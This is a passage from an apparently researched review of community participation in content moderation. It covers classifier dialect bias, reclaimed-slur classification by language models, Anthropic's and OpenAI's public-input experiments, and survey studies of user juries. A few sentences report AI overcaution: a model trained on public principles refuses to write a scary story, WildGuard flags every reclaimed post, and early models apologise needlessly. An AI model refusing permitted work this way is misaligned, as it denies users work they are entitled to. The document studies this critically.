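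Engineers can also shrink the gap without involving speakers. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, used adversarial training, which rewards a classifier for detecting toxicity and penalises it for relying on signs of dialect. This substantially reduced the share of harmless posts in African American English that the classifier flagged, and barely affected its overall performance. Sap's reminder about dialect also worked with the existing raters. New labels from speakers would have to shrink the gap more than these cheaper fixes do before one could credit participation with the improvement.

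The group error rates in this research need a qualification because datasets seldom record who wrote a post. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) estimates dialect with a statistical model built from 60 million tweets. An error rate calculated this way covers posts that the model classifies as African American English, so it excludes Black users who write in Standard English and includes White users who borrow the dialect.

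### When the moderator is a language model

When a platform moderates with a general language model instead of a trained classifier, a community can still influence the written policy, the examples in the prompt, and the test set staff use to check the results.

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested how the written policy affects the classification of reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves with affection or pride. They took 300 posts from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, each containing one of three slurs aimed at Black people, LGBTQIA+ people or women. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each use reclaimed or derogatory. Chance and Chang compared the majority judgment with the answers of four general language models and four systems built for moderation.

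Agreement was poor, ranging from −0.10 to 0.30 for the three slurs combined, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a system that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation service did better, and only after Chance and Chang added definitions to the prompt. WildGuard, designed to catch harmful requests to chatbots, flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one.

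Adding definitions moved GPT-4o, OpenAI's service and Google's Gemma 2 closer to the community's answers, but moved Llama 3 and WildChat further away. A platform could therefore adopt the wording a community wanted and make more mistakes, depending on which model it used. The outputs of two other systems, WildGuard and Meta's LlamaGuard 3, didn't vary with the prompt in this experiment, so better definitions couldn't improve them.

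The definitions also changed the models' explanations, sometimes more than their decisions. Explanations for all three slurs began to repeat words from the prompt such as "camaraderie" and "pride", while more specific words such as "affectionately" disappeared. Staff who read only the explanations might think the model was applying the community's distinction when it was mainly repeating the prompt's words.

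For most of the models, however, the longer prompt also told them to assume that the author belonged to the community. The short prompt didn't, although the human raters had answered under that assumption. Some of the improvement may therefore come from this instruction rather than from the definitions. A real platform usually has no reliable way to know whether a post's author belongs to the community.

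The comparison is cleaner for Google's ShieldGemma, because Chance and Chang changed only its hate-speech policy, adding a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation. Its F1 score for recognising reclaimed uses, which combines how many it found with how often its identifications were correct, rose from 0.45 to 0.64. On average, its estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang describe this as a uniform drop that did not help the model tell the two apart. The drop was about twice as large for reclaimed posts, however, so the model may have become better at distinguishing them. But a general loosening could produce the same pattern, because probabilities that start close to 1 tend to move less. In either case, the added statement reduced over-removal at some risk of missing more abuse.

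All the systems did worst on the slur that Black people have reclaimed. Chance and Chang suggest that this may reflect a wider tendency to put White people's language first, but the low scores may also partly reflect disagreement among the people who labelled the posts. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, agreement among community members, measured on a similar scale, was 0.21 for the slur against women, 0.15 for the one against LGBTQIA+ people and 0.06 for the one against Black people. The systems' results follow the same order. When labellers barely agree with one another, a system is unlikely to agree closely with their majority label. Only 21 people labelled the posts, all of them recruited through networks for AI researchers.

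The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may handle reclaimed language much better. Chance and Chang also wrote the definitions themselves, so their experiment shows what a clearer policy can do, but not whether a community would write a better one. They list adding examples chosen by community members to the prompt as a possible alternative, but did not test it.

On this evidence, the test set is the most promising of the three routes. With only 300 labelled posts, Chance and Chang found that a system flagged every reclaimed use. A platform that checked only average accuracy might have missed this. Such a test changes moderation only if the company acts on the result, but outsiders can also use it to compare the system before and after a change.

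A cheaper substitute, which involves nobody from the community, is to ask a language model to answer as though it were a member of the group. Jradi, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2026) found that giving a model a demographic persona made it less confident about hate speech without bringing its judgments closer to those of humans. Xu and Jurgens warn that personas can amplify stereotypes and that they explain only a small part of the variation between people.

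### Who fills the seats

Critics of choosing jurors by identity can point to jury learning's own results. Without information about individual raters, the model's predictions of their scores were off by an average of 0.81 points, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary classifier and 0.61 for the full model. Group membership alone produced less than a third of the full model's improvement over the ordinary classifier. Xu and Jurgens report mixed evidence on whether demographic information helps at all, and warn against inferring a person's opinion from the average of their group.

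Gordon and colleagues reply that they model individuals for this reason. A seat reserved for a Black woman goes to a particular rater, whose predicted score may differ from that of other Black women. This avoids treating the group as unanimous, but reserving the seat still changes the expected verdict only if Black women's scores differ on average from those of the people they replace. Where identity predicts little about raters' scores, a platform could choose jurors by any other characteristic the dataset records. Kumar and colleagues found that people who had been harassed judged comments differently, so a jury of people with that experience might represent the targets of abuse better than one picked by race or gender.

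Disagreement within a group is another difficulty, since the platform must either keep or remove the post. Jury learning at least measures the disagreement, which the median verdict alone would not show. If 85 of the 100 juries call a comment toxic, the verdict depends little on which members of each group were drawn. If only 52 do, the platform could send the comment for human review.

Someone must also choose the jury, and could choose badly or in bad faith. Gordon and colleagues accept that a practitioner who picks racist jurors will get a racist classifier. They argue that ordinary training also relies on a jury, which nobody chose deliberately and which was 74% White in their data. They want platforms to publish the jury's composition, let the public try out other juries, and allow affected people to challenge the selection, much as lawyers can contest the removal of jurors in American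 courts.

That answers the complaint about hidden choices, but the platform still chooses unless it agrees to be bound by the challenges. Gordon and colleagues also worry that companies could use a jury to deflect blame for decisions that remain their responsibility. The jurors are predictions, so they cannot deliberate or change their minds. If a slur has changed its meaning in a community since the raters labelled their comments, the predictions won't reflect the change until someone collects new labels.

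## Public input into the rules of language models

A platform that moderates with a general language model also relies on what the model's developer has trained it to treat as harmful. Anthropic and OpenAI have each asked about 1,000 members of the public how their models should behave. Neither company tested the results on moderation decisions, so both exercises provide only indirect evidence about moderation. But Anthropic trained one model on the public's principles and a matching model on the company's own principles, which allows a rare and fairly direct comparison between having public input and not having it.

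### From votes to principles

Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI, uses a list of principles called a constitution. The chatbot produces two responses to a prompt, and a grader model picks the one that better fits a principle such as "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive". Anthropic trains a preference model on many such choices and uses it to reward the chatbot for responses like the ones picked. Changing the principles therefore changes which responses the training rewards.

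*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, had the public write such a list. They recruited 1,002 US adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but they could not match the sample by race because the survey company's tools did not track it. They also screened out people who had not read about or discussed generative AI, since pilot participants without that background had submitted off-topic statements.

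Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before proposing one. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 34 per person. The Collective Intelligence Project then cut the list to 275 statements by removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and requests that this kind of training could not satisfy, such as having the AI report crimes.

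Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted, one nearly twice the size of the other. Each statement's score was the product of its support in the two groups:

consensus = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B).

Huang and colleagues took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. This set the cut-off score at 0.723. They merged overlapping statements and reworded each one as an instruction for choosing between responses. The public constitution had 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's. About half of the concepts appeared in both. The public constitution put more weight on objectivity and accessibility, and more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid.

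### How a minority fares under a consensus rule

Multiplying the two opinion groups' agreement rates protects the smaller group. If 98% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one agreed with a statement, about 78% of all participants would support it, but it would score only 0.39. Even rates of 90% and 80% would give a score of 0.72, just below the cutoff.

However, Polis forms its groups from voting patterns, and a minority community may be spread across both groups. If it makes up 13% of each, a statement that all its members oppose still scores 0.727 when 98% of everyone else agrees, which is enough to make it a principle. A statement that all its members support needs the agreement of about 83% of everyone else. A statement can therefore become a principle despite a small community's unanimous objection, and the community's own ideas become principles only if they are popular with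 other people.

Participants proposed three statements about making AI accessible to disabled people, which neither Anthropic's constitution nor the 21 starting statements had mentioned, and these were popular enough to become a principle. The starting statements also included calls for the AI to respect non-Western perspectives, prioritise marginalised communities and correct historical injustices, but none of these is among the final 75 principles. Anthropic's own list has four principles about avoiding offence to people from non-Western or less industrialised societies. Replacing this list with the public's would remove all four, although the public's list does include a general principle about accepting people of all races, religions and backgrounds. Few of the people the four principles protect could have voted, because the sample was American.

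Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Alignment*, used a stricter test. They asked samples of about 300 Americans what a chatbot should achieve when people ask it about mental health, and kept an objective only if it had more than 75% support overall and more than 66% in every demographic segment, including those defined by age, gender, ethnicity and religion. An objective that every member of a 13% ethnic minority opposed would therefore fail. The test works less well for very small groups, since a community that is 2% of the population would supply only about six of the 300 participants. It also gives a minority no way to add a rule that only they want, though it can help them block a harmful one.

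Konya and colleagues also object to principles as vague as "Choose the response that has the most good qualities", which is on the public's list in Huang's experiment. In Constitutional AI, the grader model decides which qualities are good. In their own design, the public sets the objectives and seven mental health experts write precise rules for reaching them. A language model scored 65 responses against those rules, and its scores correlated strongly with the experts' judgments (0.84, where 1 is perfect). However, they didn't train a chatbot on the rules, so their study doesn't show whether the design changes what a model does.

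### What changed in the trained model

Huang and colleagues trained a "Public" model on the new constitution and a "Standard" model on Anthropic's. Both had the same size, data, prompts, number of training steps and random seeds. Human raters compared the models' responses, and Elo scores, a type of rating borrowed from chess, summarise which model's responses they preferred.

| Test | Public model | Standard model |
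|---|---|---|
| Language understanding (MMLU), correct answers | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School maths (GSM8K), correct answers | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harm comparison, Elo | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

Scores for knowledge, maths and helpfulness hardly changed. The 22-point gap in the last row just reaches statistical significance and means that raters picked the Standard model's response about 53% of the time. The paper labels this score "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so it is unclear which model the raters thought was safer.

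The clearest difference was in stereotyping. A test called BBQ asks questions about people without giving enough information to answer them, and measures how far the model's answers follow social stereotypes. The Public model had lower bias scores than the Standard model on all nine social dimensions tested, and the difference was especially large for disability status and physical appearance. Huang and colleagues published these scores only as a bar chart. Anthropic called the difference "clear but small" in an earlier blog post about the experiment, *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023).

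Although the Public model was trained on the public's principles, its answers to questions from American opinion surveys were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative than the Standard model's for every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. This makes sense if people wanted an impartial chatbot rather than one that shared their views.

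Individual responses also differed. The Public model explained the evidence that the moon landings happened, while the Standard model replied that it had no view. Asked for a very scary story about death, the Standard model wrote one and the Public model refused, apparently because participants had voted for a principle favoring the "least scary" response. A platform that applied that principle to posts would remove ghost stories. But two of the researchers wrote the test prompts to bring out differences between the constitutions, so these examples don't show how often the two models would differ in ordinary use.

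### Did the public's principles reduce the bias?

Anthropic argues that only the constitution can explain any difference between the two models, because everything else was the same. That would be more convincing with more than one reported model per constitution. Training a model again with a different random seed can change its scores, and using the same seed for both models doesn't show how much. If the nine scores were independent and equally likely to improve or worsen, all nine would improve by chance only once in 512 tries. But they come from one pair of models, so a single lucky run could lower all of them together.

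A third model in the experiment, Claude Instant 1.2, gives some idea of how much factors other than public input matter. It was a product Anthropic had already released, with the same size and architecture as the other two models, and it had been trained on Anthropic's own principles. The Public model was less biased than Claude Instant on only six of the nine dimensions. On the other three, the Standard model must therefore have been more biased than Claude Instant by at least as much as it was more biased than the Public model. Something other than the choice of constitution produced that gap, possibly the product features Anthropic had added to Claude Instant. Those features make the comparison less clean, but it still shows that differences of this size can arise without public input.

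Anthropic also had to rework the training because its first attempts produced "annoying" models, which could answer "hey" by apologising for earlier harmful responses. The team gave less weight to the harmlessness data until human evaluators were satisfied. Anthropic has not reported bias scores for the earlier versions, so it is unclear whether the Public model's advantage would hold under a different weighting.

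If the constitution did cause the improvement, its wording may matter more than its source. The grader model isn't told who proposed a principle, so public involvement can affect the model only through the text. The two texts differed in several ways. Anthropic's principles were longer and more repetitive, using the word "harmless" six times, while the researchers had merged duplicates in the public's list. Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the difference in density matters. To find out, it could have asked its staff for a second list as short and positively worded as the public's, and trained a model on that. If bias fell just as much, redrafting the principles would have been enough to reduce it without a public vote.

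Training both models on the same set of prompts probably put the public's principles at a disadvantage, since some may not have been relevant to any of the prompts. A principle about disability, for instance, can't change a model much if few prompts raise the subject. Anthropic calls the shared set "likely a mistake", so the experiment may have understated what the new principles could do.

### The principle that reached a product

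The researchers had told participants that they would use the rules "to directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior". They did so in the research model, but there is no sign that the full public constitution was ever used in a released one. According to Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), most of the principles behind the Claude 3 models, released in March 2024, were those Anthropic had published in May 2023. The company added one principle from the public process, that the model should be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them.

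This is still unusually good evidence that participation changed a rule. The idea was missing from the company's list and from the starting statements, participants proposed it, and the company credits them for it. Their input changed a product, so this was not consultation theatre as defined earlier. The evidence that the rule changed the model's behaviour is weaker. Anthropic says the new principle lowered stereotype bias in Claude 3, but it cites the earlier experiment, in which all the principles changed together. Isolating this principle's effect would require two versions of the same model, one trained with it and one without.

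### OpenAI asks people to rank responses

OpenAI publishes the rules for its models in a document called the Model Spec. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company compared that document with the views of about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could give their reasons in their own language.

Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably want different things. For each prompt, they ranked four possible responses, explained their ranking, and wrote or scored criteria for a good response. They did not have to read the Spec. Judging specific responses avoids one weakness of Anthropic's design, in which people could agree on a principle such as fairness and still disagree about how the model should apply it.

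OpenAI then had a language model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses according to the Spec. On average, participants agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% agreement is hard to interpret without a baseline. If it was measured on pairs of responses, guessing would give 50%. It would also help to know how often participants agreed with one another, because no document can match all of them when they disagree. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranker had earlier trained on data about human preferences, which probably affects how it interprets the Spec, so some of the agreement may come from that training instead. OpenAI could check by having the same model rank the responses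 without the Spec. If it still agreed with participants 75% of the time, the Spec would account for little of the agreement.

OpenAI tried two methods of turning the disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted amendments and kept those that brought the ranker closer to the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed amendments, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed that participants would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed.

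### What OpenAI adopted and what it held back

OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally and alone decided what to do with them. It adopted some, deferred others to later work, and did not adopt the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. Some proposals only clarified ambiguous wording, because participants wanted what the Spec was already meant to say, while others would have changed a principle.

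OpenAI gave reasons for caution mainly on the subjects where participants disagreed with the Spec. Participants had judged erotica without having to consider children's safety or emotional reliance on a chatbot. They had judged individual political responses without considering that someone might use the model to target persuasion at huge numbers of people. Reviewers also asked whether the model could reliably work out a user's intent. These are fair objections to treating a ranking as a vote on policy, since an answer that is harmless when given to one person can be harmful when a million people get tailored versions. But OpenAI chose the survey's prompts and format, which couldn't show how participants would respond to the objections it later raised. If participants had discussed those risks, they might have changed their minds, or they might still have wanted the more permissive rule.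 OpenAI didn't go back to ask them or to check the final proposals with them.

OpenAI's instructions outrank those of the businesses and people using its models, and the company says it is less likely to adopt public proposals that would apply at higher levels of this hierarchy. When a platform uses an OpenAI model to moderate posts, the public therefore has the least chance of changing the rules that override the platform's prompt.

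It is hard to say how much of the adopted text came from the public. Reviewers considered the participants' preferences alongside product and behaviour changes already under way, so OpenAI might have made some of the amendments even without public input.

### A new document is not a new model

OpenAI promised to include the adopted changes in the next release of the Spec but gave no measurement of whether its models then behaved differently. *SpecEval* (2025), which tests whether models follow their own developers' published specifications, finds significant gaps. Anthropic also warns in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) that its model's outputs "might not always adhere" to the document.

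Compliance can rise without any change in the model if a company rewrites a rule to permit what its model already does. A rising rate of compliance therefore would not show that public input had worked. OpenAI published a revised Model Spec in February 2025, six months before the survey results. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) reported early results in which the company's models followed the Spec much better than its best system of May 2024 had. OpenAI credited most of the gain to better training, but allowed that some might be due to changes in the policies themselves.

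A better test would use the prompts that participants reviewed. Researchers could collect responses from the models before and after the amendments and have people judge them blind, or grade them against the criteria that participants wrote. OpenAI has published its dataset of public input, so outsiders could also do this if they still had access to the older model, but they would need to account for any other changes between the two models. OpenAI could avoid that problem by training two copies of a model that differ only in the adopted amendments, much as Anthropic did with its constitutions.

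| | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What people did | Proposed principles and voted on them | Ranked responses and gave reasons |
| How input became rules | Consensus cut-off, then merging and rewording by researchers | Drafts by a researcher or a model, then company review |
| Model without the public's input | Yes, one | None |
| Effect on released models' rules | One added principle | Several amendments |
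| Measured effect on behaviour | Less stereotyping in a research model | Not measured |

Anthropic's design is better for testing whether changing a model's written rules changes its behavior. OpenAI's project had more influence on the rules of widely used products, but it had no comparison model, so its effect on what users see is unknown.

### What the companies did next

By January 2026 Anthropic had moved away from the kind of document its participants had helped to write. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is a long explanation of the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. Askell and colleagues generally prefer cultivating good judgment to giving the model strict rules. The main authors work at Anthropic, and outside experts in fields such as law, psychology and philosophy helped, according to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes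 mean for the future of Claude*. People can vote on separate principles, as they did on Polis. It is harder to see how they would vote on an essay whose parts depend on one another, although they could still comment on it or judge the behaviour it produces.

Anthropic has kept asking people for their views. In May 2026 it described conversations with clergy, philosophers, lawyers and civic leaders that it hoped "might inform" the constitution, the values it trains into Claude and the tests it runs. It had also asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI, according to its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). On its *Societal Impacts* page, the company says it uses its research on how AI affects people to change Claude's behaviour. Readers can't use that general statement to trace a particular change to a particular group, as they could with the disability principle.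 According to Lawfare, a legal publication, it is an open question whether outside examiners of the constitution will get any real authority to amend it.

In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI still says it is investing in collective alignment. It also says the Spec has changed in response to public feedback, lessons from use and new capabilities, so it is again unclear how much of the change came from the public.

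Google and Meta are harder to assess. Meta has held deliberative forums on AI, where members of the public discuss questions about chatbots before giving their views. People who have heard and answered objections may give a company more useful advice than people who only click through statements. But in November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) listed no detailed specification for Meta's Llama or Google DeepMind's Gemini. Without a specification to check, outsiders cannot tell how much a forum influenced these models, if at all.

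### The public or the people most affected

Anthropic considered recruiting through groups such as Black in AI and Women in Machine Learning, but chose a representative sample of Americans as a manageable first step. A representative sample suits a chatbot used by the general public, but it gives little weight to the needs of a heavily harassed minority.

The results also cannot show whether minorities disagreed. Huang and colleagues had no data on race and chose not to break down the votes by other characteristics, partly to protect privacy and partly to avoid claiming that participants spoke for their demographic groups. OpenAI recruited people of different races and nationalities, but for its proposals it looked for preferences shared across the whole crowd and left disagreements for future research. It also required participants to read English, which excluded many people who post in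 the languages where moderation software makes the most mistakes.

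## Does user involvement make decisions more acceptable? Survey experiments

Involving users might be worthwhile even if it didn't change a platform's rules or the mistakes it makes. Any decision about a disputed post disappoints someone, and people may accept a decision they dislike if other users made it. Researchers have tested this mostly by describing different decision-makers to people and asking how acceptable they find each one.

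### Measuring acceptance

The surveys draw on research on courts by the political scientist James Gibson, who separates approval of a particular ruling from "diffuse support", a reserve of goodwill that leads people to tolerate rulings they oppose. Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, adapted Gibson's questions to platforms. They measured perceived legitimacy by combining respondents' levels of agreement with five statements about a decision-maker: they are satisfied with how it handled the decision, it can be trusted, it can be fair and impartial, the platform should keep using it, and it should be the authority that decides.

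People who got their way have reason to approve of almost any decision-maker, so their high scores are not very informative. It matters more how people rate a body that has just ruled against them. For example, Pan and colleagues cite research finding that Bush v. Gore, the case that settled the 2000 presidential election, did not measurably damage the US Supreme Court's standing.

A process can help the losing side by raising everyone's ratings or by narrowing the gap between winners' and losers' ratings. Only a narrower gap would mean that people mind losing less.

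### The same posts, with different people deciding

Pan and colleagues recruited 93 US Facebook users through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They chose nine real Facebook posts involving possible hate speech, misinformation or incitement to violence, mainly because people in an earlier survey had disagreed about removing them. Each participant saw four posts, each with a decision to take it down or leave it up. The researchers picked the decisions at random and attributed one to paid contractors, one to an algorithm, one to a panel of experts and one to a jury of Facebook users. Participants learned only at the end that the decisions and processes were not real.

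The expert panel scored 1.68 points higher than the user jury on a scale with a range of 20, although the researchers had expected the jury to score highest because it is democratic and independent of the company. The jury scored 0.66 points below contractors and 0.13 above the algorithm, but neither difference was statistically significant. Large platforms mostly use contractors and algorithms, so this experiment gives no sign that having a user jury decide cases would make decisions more acceptable than they are now.

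Agreement with the decision mattered far more than who made it. Each step up a five-point agreement scale added about 1.9 points, more than the gap between experts and juries, and moving from the bottom of the scale to the top added about 7.4. Part of this effect is built into the measure, because one of its five statements is about satisfaction with the decision. But that statement can account for at most four points, so people who disliked a decision must also have trusted the process less or been less willing to keep it.

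The jury also didn't make it easier for people to accept decisions they disagreed with. If it had, agreement with the decision would have affected scores less for juries than for other processes. The estimated difference was slightly in the opposite direction and was not significant. With only 93 people, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but a large one is unlikely.

Participants' comments help explain the jury's poor showing. Thirty percent worried that jurors would impose their own views, and 26% thought the selection process wouldn't be rigorous enough. One complained that Facebook users tend to be middle-aged, "not people like me who are younger". But 42% thought groups could be more trustworthy or impartial than individuals. Twenty-eight percent named juries the most trustworthy of the four processes, and 27% named them the least. Few people gave independence from Facebook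 as a reason for favouring a jury, although it is one of the main arguments for having one.

### Which juries people accept

Pan and colleagues tested only one kind of jury, but a jury could be three random users or 30 people who have passed a test. Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) varied the design in *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*. In July and August 2023, they surveyed a nationally representative sample of 3,000 Americans. Each person rated 20 hypothetical panels that decide whether content is "harmfully misleading", using the same five components of legitimacy, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 is neutral. The researchers told participants to suppose that they disagreed with each panel's decision.

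The panels differed in who sat on them and whether the members discussed the content. Lay juries also varied in size (3, 30 or 3,000 people) and in whether jurors had to pass a test of news knowledge and reasoning. Unless otherwise noted, panels in the table have three members who don't discuss the content, and lay jurors take no test.

| Who decides | Average legitimacy, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| Domain experts, with discussion | 4.33 |
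| Nationally representative jury of 30, with test and discussion | 4.21 |
| Domain experts, such as health professionals for medical claims | 4.17 |
| Politically balanced jury of 30, with test and discussion | 4.15 |
| Professional fact-checkers | 4.14 |
| Journalists | 3.72 |
| Politically balanced jury | 3.61 |
| Nationally representative jury | 3.45 |
| Jury of the platform's users | 3.15 |
| Computer algorithm | 2.97 |
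| Head of the company | 2.79 |
| Coin flip | 2.78 |

A jury of three random users scored about one point below domain experts and only slightly above an algorithm. Drawing the three from the whole population instead of the platform's users added 0.3 points. Enlarging that representative jury to 30, testing its members and letting them talk to each other added almost 0.8 more. A jury of 3,000 scored no higher than one of 30.

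Martel and colleagues conclude that the best lay juries match experts, which is true of experts who decide without discussion. Discussion also raises the experts' score, leaving them about 0.1 points ahead of the best jury. But when participants had to choose between two panels, they picked the best representative jury and the discussing experts about equally often (68% and 66% of the time).

Republicans and Democrats differed almost entirely over experts. They gave lay juries similar scores, but Republicans rated every kind of expert panel lower than Democrats did. Republicans still preferred experts to a basic jury of three. But they rated a 30-member jury with a knowledge test and discussion above experts who discussed the content, while Democrats still preferred the experts and Independents rated the two about equally. These comparisons group journalists with the other experts, which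 lowers the expert score. Since the knowledge test generally made juries more acceptable to Republicans too, Martel and colleagues suggest that Republicans object to who the experts are rather than to expertise itself.

Martel's experiment found larger differences between decision-makers than Pan's did. The gap between domain experts and a jury of users was 17% of the scale's range, compared with 8% between experts and juries in Pan's. The samples and topics differed, but the designs may also explain this. Martel's participants saw no post or actual ruling, so they could judge only the description of the panel. People who see a removed post also have an opinion about the post, and in Pan's experiment that opinion mattered most.

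Imagined disagreement is also milder than real disagreement, because the person has not lost a post or read abuse that the panel left up. And because every participant imagined disagreeing, the experiment cannot show whether a better jury narrows the gap between winners and losers or is just more popular with both.

### Indonesia and Pakistan

Most of this research is American. An exception is *Under what conditions do social media users perceive borderline content moderation as more legitimate?*, a preregistered experiment with 304 TikTok users in Indonesia and 303 in Pakistan. The experiment varied whether an algorithm, human moderators, a government agency or a civil society organisation decided on morally, emotionally or politically charged content, and whether users could contest the decision.

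In both countries, agreement with the outcome had the most consistent effect, as in Pan's experiment. Who made the decision and whether it could be contested had little direct effect, with marginal benefits only in Indonesia. The experiment did not include a user jury, but it is relevant to a common form of participation in which a platform relies on civil society groups to speak for users. Telling people that such a group had made the decision did little to make it more acceptable to them.

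One possible reason is that people in these countries don't see anyone as clearly accountable for moderation. In *Content moderation, platform governance, and legitimacy*, a thesis on TikTok in the two countries, Liu argues that governments politicise moderation while TikTok presents it as non-political, which leaves a gap in accountability. A civil society group named in a survey question is unlikely to fill that gap.

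Users gave the highest legitimacy scores to algorithmic decisions that they agreed with and could contest. When they disagreed with an algorithm's decision, however, the option to contest it was associated with significantly lower scores. Perhaps people take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the algorithm is often wrong, or perhaps they expect the appeal to fail.

Outside moderation, people also judge votes by their results. In *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), a study of how groups accept collective choices, one participant said of a proposal, "when it passed, great; when it fails, I question legitimacy". Others wanted to see how people had voted, or wanted a short explanation of why a proposal had failed. A platform could offer both without changing who decides.

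### Jurors like juries

Fan and Zhang (2020), in *Digital Juries*, found much more support for user involvement. They had 82 people take part in juries of six that judged how toxic posts were and what to do about them. Some juries voted without talking, while others deliberated in a chatroom for at least four minutes. For comparison, participants also saw a version of current practice, in which the platform announced its decision and gave a reason. Participants rated the juries higher for legitimacy, trust, equality, fairness and care, though not for effectiveness, and 55% liked current practice least. They disagreed about whether a jury's decision should bind the platform or only advise it.

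These results are compatible with Pan's, because Fan and Zhang's participants had sat on a jury and had a say in its decisions, while Pan's had only read that a jury existed. Having a say may well make a process feel fairer. But on a platform with millions of users, nearly everyone affected by a jury's decision will have had no part in it, so Pan's result is the better guide to how they would react.

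Micek and Solovey (2024), in *Examining the Impact of Digital Jury Moderation*, studied both jurors and the people affected by their decisions. They took political posts from Reddit and had small juries review the borderline ones. Each jury was all liberal or all conservative and had six minutes per case to reach a unanimous verdict. If it failed, the post stayed up. A second group of people then read the posts on an experimental platform for two weeks. Some saw the posts the juries had left up, and others saw those Reddit's moderators had left up.

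Jurors again thought the process was fair and were satisfied with its results, although some wanted clearer rules or worried about bias. Conservatives seemed less convinced than liberals that the process was a legitimate use of a platform's power, but the difference was not significant. The liberal juries removed 6 posts and the conservative juries removed 2, whereas Reddit's moderators had removed 76 and 72, respectively, from the same collections.

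The readers rated both versions similarly for how toxic the posts were and how far they agreed with them. Micek and Solovey take this as a sign that users would accept a jury system, but the evidence is thin. Only 24 people took part in this stage, 13 of them in the jury condition, so the experiment could reliably have detected only a very large difference. Nothing indicates that the readers knew who had moderated the posts, and they were asked about the posts, not about anyone's right to decide. The study can't rule out that a jury might remove too little without readers noticing, or that it might be unpopular with people who know about it.

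### Nobody asked the people most affected

None of these experiments tests a panel drawn from the people a post attacks, or from a group whose harmless posts are often removed. Such experiments are hard to find elsewhere in the literature. Martel's options include fact-checkers, platform users and a coin flip, but no panel of people who have experienced the harm in question. The published comparisons also don't show how members of an affected group rate the existing options. Pan's 93 participants included about three Black people, and 27 of the 31 jurors who completed Micek and Solovey's moderation stage were men.

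The closest evidence is the experiment described earlier in which Black Americans saw a post about racism suppressed. It shows that moderation decisions can affect a group's sense of belonging, but the researchers varied what happened to the post, not who made the decision.

A suitable experiment could apply Pan's method to posts that attack a particular group. Researchers would attribute the same decisions to a panel of general users, a panel of experts and a panel made up mostly of people from that group. They would also survey enough members of the group to report their answers separately. Some of this work might already be possible with the data Martel and colleagues have published. A representative sample of 3,000 should include several hundred Black respondents, and if the files record race, researchers could check whether those respondents find a representative jury as acceptable as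 other respondents do.

Reporting the two sets of answers separately matters because a panel could gain acceptance in one group and lose it in another. Pan's participants feared that jurors would follow their own agenda, and some people would probably say the same of a panel of abuse victims. Suppose a community makes up 5% of users, and a panel of its members raises the community's legitimacy ratings by one point but lowers everyone else's by a tenth of a point. The average across all users falls by about 0.05 points. A platform that looked only at the average would reject the panel, even though the people with the most at stake gained far more than anyone else lost.

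### Acceptance without better decisions

Some changes that make a jury more acceptable could make its decisions worse for a minority. In the earlier example of an abusive post and a 13% minority, three random jurors voting by majority would remove the post about 30% of the time, and 30 jurors only about 4% of the time. Yet Martel's participants gave clearly higher scores to juries of 30. They may have assumed that more people make fewer mistakes, which is true only when most jurors can recognise the abuse.

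Discussion might change this, because minority jurors could explain what the others have missed, but it could also work against them. Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021) report in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?* that online juries are about as consistent as individuals, partly because discussion strengthens the view that most jurors held at the start. Two of Micek and Solovey's jurors described social pressure to change their votes. A consistent jury may look fair to bystanders even if it repeatedly makes the same mistake about one group's posts.

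There is still a good case for valuing acceptance in itself. Platforms have to rule on many disputed posts where no answer would seem right to everyone. If people trust the process, they can lose an argument without concluding that the platform is corrupt. A moderation practitioner interviewed for *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) said that people need not like a decision if they respect how the platform reached it. Micek and Solovey add that juries give users a share in governing the spaces they use, which may be worth having even if users' experience doesn't otherwise improve.

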